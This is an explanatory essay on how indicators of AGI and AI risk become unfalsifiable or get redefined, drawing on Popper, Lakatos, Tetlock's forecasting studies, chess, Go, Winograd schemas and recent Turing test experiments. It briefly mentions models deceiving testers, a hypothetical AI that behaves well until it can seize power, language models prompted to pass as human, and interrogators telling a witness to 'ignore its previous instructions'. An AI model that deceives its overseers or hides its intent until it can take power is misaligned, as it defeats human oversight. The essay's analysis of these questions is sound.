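# Unfalsifiable and Shifting Indicators of AGI and AI Risk

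## What lets an indicator fail, and what stops it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers, companies and governments watch for signs that AGI is near or that AI is about to cause a catastrophe. An indicator is an observable event or measurement proposed as such a sign. Past indicators include a program's victory over the world chess champion, scores on sets of test problems, and cases in which a model deceived its testers. An indicator fires when the event happens or the measurement reaches the specified value.

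Some indicators carry no information because the people who rely on them would hold the same view whatever happened. Supporters of a claim may explain away the absence of an expected sign, and critics may rewrite a criterion once a machine has met it. In other cases, nobody can ever tell whether the event occurred. Both people who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it can use indicators in these ways. The tools for noticing this come from the philosophy of science, probability theory and the psychology of forecasting.

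Indicators of capability concern what a system can do, such as translating a novel or finding a flaw in software, while indicators of danger concern harm that a system has done, has tried to do, or would help someone else do. People often use capability as evidence of danger, but this requires further assumptions. For example, treating a program's proof of a difficult theorem as a warning assumes that the same skill would help a system escape human control, and that the system would use it that way. Either assumption could be false even if the proof is correct. Danger is also harder to observe directly. Anyone can rerun a mathematics test, but no responsible laboratory would give a model to terrorists to find out whether it helps them. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as a written virology quiz or a simulated network to attack, and then disagree about how much can be concluded from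 the results.

### Falsifiability and the rescue of a theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if someone can specify observations that would prove it wrong. A theory is false if something it predicts does not happen, but a successful prediction proves much less, because a false theory can also imply true predictions. For Popper, a good theory is one that has passed tests it could have failed. He regarded it as a sin against science to save a refuted theory by adding an assumption just for that purpose, or by reinterpreting the theory so that the result no longer contradicts it.

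Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, thought Popper's standard far too strict, because it would have made astronomers give up theories that he thought they were right to keep. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, and they kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered something better. Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, but nobody detected a shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published.

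His explanation was that a theory cannot be tested on its own. Newton's laws alone do not predict what an astronomer will see in the night sky; the astronomer must add assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. A failed prediction shows only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is wrong. Scientists keep the theory's central claims, which Lakatos called the "hard core", and adjust the added assumptions, which he called the "protective belt".

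If rescue is sometimes reasonable, there has to be a way of telling when it is not. Lakatos proposed to judge a series of theories by what each repair brings with it. A research programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new and surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return, and it did. A programme is degenerating if the repairs yield no new predictions, or only false ones. Lakatos's example was Marxism. It had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and when the revolution came in Russia its defenders produced an explanation afterwards. (Lakatos was himself a former Stalinist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would leave Soviet Marxism outside science.)

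The same test works for claims about AI. Suppose an economist who believes AGI is near predicts that translators will lose most of their work within two years, but two years later most still have their jobs. The economist can keep the claim that AGI is near and add that firms adopt new tools slowly, which may well be true. The addition is justified if it leads to a new prediction that proves correct, for instance that newly founded agencies will employ far fewer translators than old ones. If it only explains away the failure, the claim is degenerating. The test also applies to a sceptic who said that no program could translate poetry without understanding it, then decided after reading some good machine translations that the task never needed understanding. The sceptic should be able to name another task at which programs will keep failing.

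For questions about AGI and AI risk, it helps to call a claim unfalsifiable if it is compatible with every outcome that anyone could observe before the claim stops mattering. Such a claim may still be true, but great confidence in it deserves suspicion because the confidence cannot have come from observation.

### What silence is worth

Popper's criterion is all or nothing, but most indicators only shift the odds that a claim is true. How far the odds should shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way.

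As an invented example, suppose someone gives a claim a 30% probability before looking at an indicator, which statisticians call the prior. The indicator fires with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of firing is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. In 100 such situations, the claim is true in 30, and the indicator fires in 18 of those. The claim is false in the other 70, and the indicator fires in 14 of those. The claim is therefore true in 18 of the 32 situations where the indicator fires, so firing should raise the probability from 30% to 56%. The claim is true in 12 of the 68 situations where the indicator doesn't fire, so not firing should lower the probability to 18%.

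The average of these two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is 30%, the same as the starting point. This always holds for someone who reasons consistently, because if she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she would already have grounds to raise it.

A person might accept the indicator when it fires but explain away the result when it does not, perhaps by saying that the system was hiding its ability or that the test came a little early. His belief then rises from 30% to 56% if the indicator fires and stays at 30% if it does not.

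| Outcome | How often | Belief if silence counts | Belief if silence is explained away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator fires | 32% | 56% | 56% |
| Nothing fires | 68% | 18% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 30% | 38% |

Before he has seen anything, he can expect to move from 30% to 38% on average, and no possible result would make him less convinced. The error also accumulates across indicators. Suppose the claim is false and he watches ten independent indicators of this kind. On average, two will fire by chance. If he counts those two and ignores the other eight, he goes from 30% to 79%, whereas counting all ten would take him down to about 1.5%.

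It is inconsistent to count an indicator's firing as evidence for a claim while insisting that its not firing means nothing. The indicator must either fire or not fire, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1 whether the claim is true or false. If not firing is equally probable in both cases, then firing is too, so it isn't evidence for the claim either.

An indicator's failure to fire can legitimately be weak evidence against a claim. If the indicator has a 5% chance of firing when the claim is true and a 0.1% chance when it is false, firing would raise belief in the claim from 30% to about 96%, while not firing would lower it only to 29%. Such an indicator is a smoking gun, nearly conclusive when found, though its absence hardly matters. But a person can use this defence only if they admitted beforehand that the indicator would probably not fire even if the claim were true.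 It is not open to someone who announced the sign as something to expect and called it rare only after it failed to appear.

### Features that stop an indicator failing

In practice, few people attach probabilities to their indicators. Readers can usually tell that a prediction is hard to falsify from its wording or from the available ways to check it. Seven features protect a claim from failure.

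- There is no date. "Machines will one day do all office work" cannot turn out wrong on any particular day.
- There is no magnitude. A forecast of "significant" job losses fits a fall of 2% and a fall of 40%.
- There is no named judge, so each side reads the same evidence and declares itself the winner.
- The terms have no definition. "Real understanding" and "loss of control" are common examples, and people can tighten or loosen them after the event.
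- Supporters treat silence as neutral, with the consequences worked out above.
- Nobody will run the test, because it is too expensive, too dangerous or illegal, or because the only company able to run it has no wish to.
- The outcome becomes visible only when it is too late to act on it. A prediction that an AI system will behave well until it is strong enough to seize power has this feature, and much of the dispute over whether arguments for AI catastrophe are testable turns on it.

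Forecasters can make a vague prediction testable by adding a date, a magnitude, a judge and definitions. "AI will soon transform translation" becomes "by 31 December 2028 the national statistics office will report at least 20% fewer working translators than in 2025". Such a prediction is resolvable, meaning that a stated judge can call it true or false by a stated date from stated evidence. The written rules for doing so are its resolution criteria. Readers make a separate mistake when they treat the absence of evidence as neutral. They can avoid it by writing down in advance what that absence would change, which scientists call pre-registration.

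Careful wording cannot fix an indicator that depends on a test nobody will run or an outcome that arrives too late. The most anyone can do is look for an earlier, safer observation whose likelihood ratio is not 1. There may be none, in which case it would be a mistake to conclude that the danger is unreal or to cite the quiet years as confirmation of it.

Vague probability words make a prediction look modest. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. A writer who says that AGI might arrive by 2030 can claim credit if it does and say they were only being cautious if it doesn't.

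### What political experts did when they were wrong

The best evidence on how people treat their own failed predictions comes from world politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting forecasts from foreign-policy experts in the 1980s and published the full results in 2005. The 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Jason Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely each was. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock could check the predictions because they were numbers about definite outcomes.

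In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, the economist Bryan Caplan summarises a 1999 paper by Tetlock, reporting that experts who called themselves at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. One question, put to Soviet specialists in 1988, was whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993.

The experts who had most reason to be surprised by events remained nearly as confident in their understanding of politics as those who had less. Tetlock catalogued the defences they used. A common one was that the predicted event had almost happened. Specialists who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to tighten its grip said that the hardliners' coup against Gorbachev in 1991 had nearly succeeded. Specialists who had expected white minority rule to last in South Africa said that it would have done so but for two unusual leaders, de Klerk and Mandela. Other experts said that only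 their timing was off and the event would still come. Others said that politics is unpredictable anyway, which is hard to reconcile with having been 80% certain.

Any of these replies can be reasonable. Coups do sometimes nearly succeed, and a forecast can be a year early and right about everything else. Tetlock did not treat every defence as bias. The sign of bias was that experts who had been wrong often said they were almost right, but experts who had been right very rarely said they were almost wrong, although near misses must occur in both directions. Tetlock found a similar double standard when he showed experts hypothetical new historical evidence and randomly varied which side it favoured. They examined it sceptically only when it went against their views.

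Defences of this sort also let opposing camps keep their views after an event that neither predicted. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals of the 1980s feared Reagan would drive the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither camp foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, yet almost everyone felt vindicated by them. Conservatives said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform.

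Tetlock found the defences more frequent among experts who scored high on need for closure, roughly a liking for quick and final answers. He called these experts hedgehogs and the low scorers foxes. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, his 2002 chapter, likewise reports more overconfidence and more clinging to old beliefs among experts who prefer simple, closed explanations. According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% of the distance that the rules of probability prescribed, and hedgehogs about 19%. In the worked example above, where silence ought to lower belief from 30% to 18%, a fox would stop at about 23% and a hedgehog at about 28%.

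These were political experts who were promised anonymity and offered no prize for accuracy. AI forecasters may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to behave better. Their questions are newer, their key terms are vaguer, and many have reputations or money tied to one answer.

### When is it fair to change the criterion?

Sometimes a criterion really is bad, and the honest course is to replace it. Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after seeing a result, for a reason that one would not have given otherwise. That definition refers to what somebody would have said in other circumstances, which nobody can observe. Three questions get at it indirectly:

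1. Did anyone name the flaw before the result?
2. Would the reason apply whoever had passed?
3. Do the people who made the old prediction still score it as written?

Suppose a critic says that passing the medical licensing exam would show that a machine has clinical understanding. A program passes, and the critic replies that the exam only tests memory. If she or others had been raising that objection for years, the result has only made it relevant. An objection first raised after the result needs more support, but it could still be sound, because people discover some flaws in a test only when a machine exploits them.

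The question about who passed is whether she would say the same of a human student. If she would let a student with that mark treat patients, memory cannot be her whole reason. She might answer that the program had seen the exam questions during training, which is a better reason because it would also disqualify a student who had stolen the exam paper.

The remaining question is whether people admit that an earlier prediction was wrong. It is the easiest to answer, and failing to do so is the hardest to excuse. When the program passes the exam that the critic predicted it would fail, she only has to record that she was wrong under the old terms, and she can still argue for better terms in future. The same applies on the other side to a forecaster who named a year for AGI, saw the year go by and now names a later one. The new date may be the more sensible estimate, but the old prediction was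 still wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all of a person's forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens and 70% to one that does not. Her forecasts score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so her average is 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% to both questions.

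Squaring the error also rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain, where lower is better. Someone who says only that the event "might" happen can avoid this test. He can claim to have meant 0.9 if it happens and 0.1 if it does not, and give himself a score of 0.01 either way.

There is some evidence that people make better forecasts when they know they will be scored. From 2011 to 2013 a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions, officially measured by cumulative Brier scores. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won, and its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report very little overconfidence among its members, about as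 much as among weather forecasters. The contrast with the earlier experts is striking, but it may not be due to scoring alone, because the project also selected its forecasters, trained many of them and put some into teams, and the questions were different.

The score depends on how hard the questions are, so it compares people fairly only when they have answered the same ones. When someone has made only a few forecasts, it also depends heavily on luck. And it requires an outcome, so a forecast that depends on a condition can't be scored if the condition never occurs.

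## Chess, Go and pronoun puzzles as tests of intelligence

People have proposed chess, the board game Go and a set of pronoun puzzles as tests of general intelligence in machines. Programs have passed all three tests, so we can compare what people expected of a winning program with the programs that won.

### Chess

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, said in 1957 that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. In 1958, he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess players make plans, anticipate an opponent and judge positions too complicated to calculate, and at the time only people could do this well.

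The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and moods, and might turn down a game: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter gave no date, but a single counterexample would refute the prediction.

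IBM's chess machine Deep Blue worked by search. It listed its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so there are 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or about 1.5 million, possible sequences of four moves. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores each position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up features of the board. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gives a simple version, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with adjustments for where the pieces stand and how safe the king is. The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that it will choose the best move for itself and that the opponent will choose the worst one for the program.

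A program can skip most of these lines. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move. Simon and Newell were among several people who independently invented this shortcut, known as alpha-beta pruning. Looking 14 single moves ahead in chess would mean examining more than a billion trillion positions, but by the newspaper's figures pruning leaves 50 or 60 billion. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it could examine those in four or five minutes. A human player examines about two a second, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001).

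Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won a six-game rematch in 1997. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attributed the win to a chip designed for chess search, extensive parallel computing, extra search along selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games, none of which would help a program talk about poetry.

Davis wrote his review between the two matches. He considered Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved", since a machine that could beat almost anyone could not answer "What is checkmate?" Yet he also argued that the 1996 match had, in a deeper sense, proved Hofstadter right, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses, and this power of abstraction was Hofstadter's real subject. Davis added that the essential point would stand even if a later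 program overcame this advantage. He may well have been right about abstraction, but he could not consistently count Kasparov's win as proof if a loss would not have changed his conclusion.

After 1997 many commentators played down Deep Blue's achievement. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED described it as "less a marvel of Artificial Intelligence than of engineering". Fogel, Hays and colleagues, in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attributed fifty years of progress in computer chess mainly to faster hardware and better-optimised software, and hardly at all to anything that might be called AI. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter says that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" and complains that it reveals nothing about how people play. That is a reasonable complaint about Deep Blue's scientific value, but it doesn't bear on whether his 1979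 prediction came true.

### Go

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, a New York Times reporter proposed Go as a harder test, writing that if a computer ever beat a human champion, it would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose territory and capture the other's stones. A player typically has about 200 possible moves, so looking four moves ahead gives 1.6 billion possibilities, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Even with pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. The search would also have been little use, because nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function. All the stones have the same value, and a single one can change who controls a large area. Strong players recognise at a glance whether a group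 of stones is safe, but programmers found it very hard to turn that skill into rules.

David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told the New York Times that a program would have to "play smart like a person". The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer won, perhaps longer. In 2002, Katie Hafner's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, in the same newspaper, still reported that programming Go "goes to the core of artificial intelligence". Simon and his colleagues had used almost the same words about chess.

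The chess site ChessBase disagreed in *Forget chess*. It granted that work on Go might lead to breakthroughs in simulating intuition, but thought it far more likely that someone would find a brute-force solution first, as had happened in chess.

The winning program was AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (David Silver and colleagues, 2016) describes its design. AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. One network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another learned from self-played games to estimate which side would win from a given position. AlphaGo still searched a tree of moves, but the first network directed the search towards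 a few plausible moves and the second helped to score the positions it reached. AlphaGo had learned the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write. In its first formal match, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

According to *Computer Go*, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank, and in 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

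AlphaGo won nineteen years after Hut predicted that a win "may" take a hundred, though the word "may" meant his prediction was not strictly false. Fotland was right that brute force would not be enough, since AlphaGo also needed something like a player's sense of position. ChessBase was wrong about the method but right that a program without general intelligence could win, since AlphaGo could only play Go.

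It is harder to judge whether the newspaper's sign was a good one, because "truly beginning" is so vague. Someone who dates the recent advances in AI from 2016 could call it accurate. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) offers some support for this, stating that AlphaGo's combination of self-play and learning from wins and losses greatly influenced AI research.

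### Winograd schemas

The third test came from Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because chat programs could do well in it by joking and changing the subject. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the full proposal in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2012. One of their examples is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

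A Winograd schema is a pair of such sentences, named after Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972. The test gives a program only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. The pairing is meant to defeat shortcuts. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so on average it does no better than guessing.

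The authors also excluded sentences that a program could solve from word associations. "Racecar" often appears near "fast", so they changed a racecar to a delivery truck. They believed the remaining puzzles were "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of text would probably not help much. To do better than guessing, a program would have to work out what was going on, for instance that things fail to fit when they are too large or their container is too small. They claimed only that a program that passed would be doing something we would say shows thinking in people, not that it would really be thinking.

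For several years, no program passed the test. Six programs entered the only formal contest, in 2016, which used 60 related pronoun problems taken from ordinary text. None won a prize, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Scores then rose quickly, as the results collected by Kocijan and colleagues show.

| Date | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entrant in the contest | 58% |
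| 2018 | Hand-written rules that search for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a language model with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on similar puzzles | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a larger language model without such training | 88.3% |

Guessing scores 50%. People scored 92.1% in one study that used about half of the sentences and 86.5% in another that used them all, so the best programs had reached the human range.

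A language model learns to predict words from a very large amount of text. Researchers often apply one to these puzzles by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and choosing the version the model gives the higher probability. The model needs no explicit rule about containers.

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the test's three authors, helped write an analysis of why programs were able to beat it. The main mistake they admit is assuming that the puzzles could be solved only the way people solve them. They also cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the models' success to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge picked up from the training text. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) likewise concludes that a program could exploit weaknesses in the test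 without having human-level intelligence.

Some of these flaws were too small to explain the result. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set could be solved using word associations. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%, far below 90%. Elazar's criticisms also concerned models with extra training on this kind of task, so they do not account for GPT-3's performance. The stronger evidence that models lacked common sense was that when they chose the right answer, they often could not pick out the right explanation for it. But that finding applies to the models of the time and is only weak evidence about later ones.

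### The AI effect

The AI effect is the complaint that people stop regarding an ability as intelligent once a machine has it. In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025), a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better. The article credits Hofstadter with arguing that people demote such abilities to mere mechanical skills to keep humanity special. Hofstadter's own "so what?" about Deep Blue is the kind of remark this complaint is about.

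The usual reply to the charge of shifting standards is that the critics have learned something. If a program that can do nothing else passes a test, the test was a poor proxy for general intelligence and should be dropped. The same event can fit both descriptions, so it helps to ask whether anyone named the flaw beforehand, whether the objection would apply no matter who had passed, and whether people still score the old prediction as written.

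The critics of the Winograd test have an excellent record on the first point. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by e-mail that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably crack the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the program that scored 72.5%. Charles Ortiz suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers. Levesque himself asked in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014) what we learn when "cheap tricks" produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. Kocijan and colleagues say these early critics were correct, which slightly overstates Hofstadter's success, because he expected ingenious methods for one narrow puzzle and the method that succeeded was a general one for modelling text.

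ChessBase had also pointed out the flaw in the Go test in advance. There is less evidence that anyone did this for chess. Davis described Deep Blue's narrowness before it beat Kasparov, but by then the machine existed and he could see how it worked.

Some of these objections would apply to a person as well as a machine, and others would not. Davis's complaint is fair, because we would also wonder about a person who produced a champion's moves but could not say what checkmate is. The complaint that Deep Blue won by speed is weaker, because nobody marks down a human player for calculating faster than a rival. A demand for explanations would be fair only if people could meet it, and Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, doubted that many could. He thought that most people, if asked why a sack of potatoes had to be moved before the flour underneath it, would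 just say that the potatoes were on top.

Kocijan and colleagues admit that they were wrong about the test. They put the word "defeat" in their title and state that both of the test's central assumptions were false: that a program that passed would have common sense, and that it could act intelligently in general. They are less careful about older predictions. They write that nobody had believed chess or Go to be essential to building an intelligent agent, which is hard to reconcile with what Simon's group wrote in 1958 and what the New York Times wrote in 1997.

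Davis had also said in advance what a pass would show. In 2015 he wrote that if statistical techniques were enough for resolving pronouns, he "would be ready to believe that they suffice for intelligence generally". He thought this extremely unlikely, but it happened four years later, and he then co-wrote a paper concluding that the test had been inadequate. He had good reasons for changing his mind, some of which other people had given him years earlier, but he did not accept the conclusion he had said he would be ready to draw.

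### How much a pass is worth

People can wrongly infer general ability from a pass, and if they are later disappointed, they can wrongly deny that the pass was evidence at all. To see how both errors arise, suppose someone in 2012 gives a 10% chance that the next strong language program will have common sense. She thinks a program with common sense would pass the Winograd test 90% of the time, and one without it 5% of the time. A pass should then raise her estimate to 67%. If she had believed Hofstadter, she might have put the chance of a pass without common sense at 50%, and the same result would have raised her estimate to only 17%.

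People who infer too much from a pass have usually set that 5% too low, because they cannot think of a narrow way to do the task and assume that there is none. People who then dismiss the pass altogether ignore the rise from 10% to 17%. They also overlook that a failure would lower her estimate to about 1% or 2% with either set of numbers. A program that could not tell whether the trophy or the suitcase was too big clearly lacked something, though a correct answer would not prove that a program had it.

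Once researchers understand how a program works, they learn little more about it from a victory. They already knew, for example, that Deep Blue could not discuss poetry. But the victory may be evidence of how well the program's methods will work on other problems. Deep Blue's chess chips had little use outside chess, while researchers applied the learning methods behind AlphaGo to other problems.

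The Winograd result was even more informative. Davis had written in 2015 that "if we can crack pronoun resolution, we can crack a lot" of what seems to require deep knowledge and reasoning. Language models cracked it in 2019. One of their successors, GPT-4, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, as Scientific American notes, and later systems could talk fluently about science and produce websites in seconds. Anyone who attributed the 2019 models' success entirely to a bad test missed an early sign of what the method could do, though the later results do not show that those models had common sense.

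## The Turing test and the forecasting questions built on it

Levesque meant his pronoun puzzles to replace the Turing test, but it has outlasted them. Researchers still run the test, three recent language models have passed a careful version, and forecasters use it to define AGI.

### Turing's game and Turing's prediction

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 because he thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed questions and answers with a man and a woman in another room. The interrogator tries to decide which of them is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. In the version researchers now treat as standard, an interrogator exchanges text with one person and one machine, both of which claim to be the person. The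 machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This prediction is easier to check than most forecasts about AI because it has a rough date, a number and a time limit. He also predicted that by the end of the century, one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object, but people still object.

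*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, notes that the 70% figure belongs only to Turing's prediction. People often mistake it for the test's pass mark. Meeting the prediction is much easier than passing the test, because an interrogator who guesses is right half the time, and a machine that people catch 70% of the time is still fairly easy to tell from a person.

### A prize, a false alarm and a bet

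In 1991 Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest for conversation programs. The best entrant each year won a bronze medal, and a silver medal was reserved for a program that could fool half the judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the 2018 final. Four judges each held four 25-minute rounds, questioning one program and one person in each. Mitsuku, which won the bronze medal, did not come close to fooling half the judges.

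The post notes that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. With only four judges, this would happen often. If nobody can tell a program from a person, it fools each judge with probability one half, and it fools at least two of the four, enough for the silver medal, only 69% of the time. No program ever won that medal. The organisers ran the contest without judges in 2019 and then stopped holding it.

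In June 2014, the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its ignorance and odd English, and it convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, and the organisers turned this into a pass mark of fooling them at least 30% of the time.

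The inventor Ray Kurzweil had reason to welcome this announcement, because in 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. Under Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Their rules, published in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), are much stricter than five minutes of chat. Three judges interview the computer and three people for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must also do well when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human. A committee organises the test, which includes at least three such trials.

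Kurzweil did not claim victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found Eugene Goostman lacking, published a conversation with it to show why, and said he expected a long run of dubious claims before a real pass. He and Kapor had no dispute because they had agreed on detailed rules twelve years earlier.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The strongest evidence that a machine has passed the Turing test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen first released as a draft in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows, one with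 a person and one with a program, and had up to five minutes before deciding which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

The study tested three language models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1, along with ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules. Each language model received instructions that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, plus some background about the game and recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

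The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

| Program | Students | Prolific participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

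Jones and Bergen count a program as having passed if interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the person. Under this rule, any program would pass if bored interrogators clicked at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators picked the person over ELIZA in 77% of games. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than the real people it competed against, which is more than the rule requires.

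These figures show that Turing's prediction came true roughly a quarter of a century late, unless one counts Eugene Goostman. Interrogators correctly identified the person in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Without a persona, they were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa, still below Turing's 70%. His threshold was also undemanding. Against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, Prolific participants correctly identified the person 73% of the time, only three points above his threshold.

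Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the sort that Turing had imagined. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either.

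### Longer games and another language

The five-minute limit might have made the models harder to detect, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and conversations that had to last 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The longer conversations made people slightly better at spotting ELIZA but did not help them identify the human when the other witness was a language model with a persona.

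Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finland. They preregistered the prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because it had presumably learned from far less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Thirty-six people completed games of 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the program and 3 were undecided, so the model passed.

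The judges' main mistake was to trust slang. In 23 exchanges they explained their choice by saying that an answer sounded like spoken Finnish, and they were right in two and wrong in fifteen. In earlier imitation games between groups of people, language had been the most reliable way to identify an outsider.

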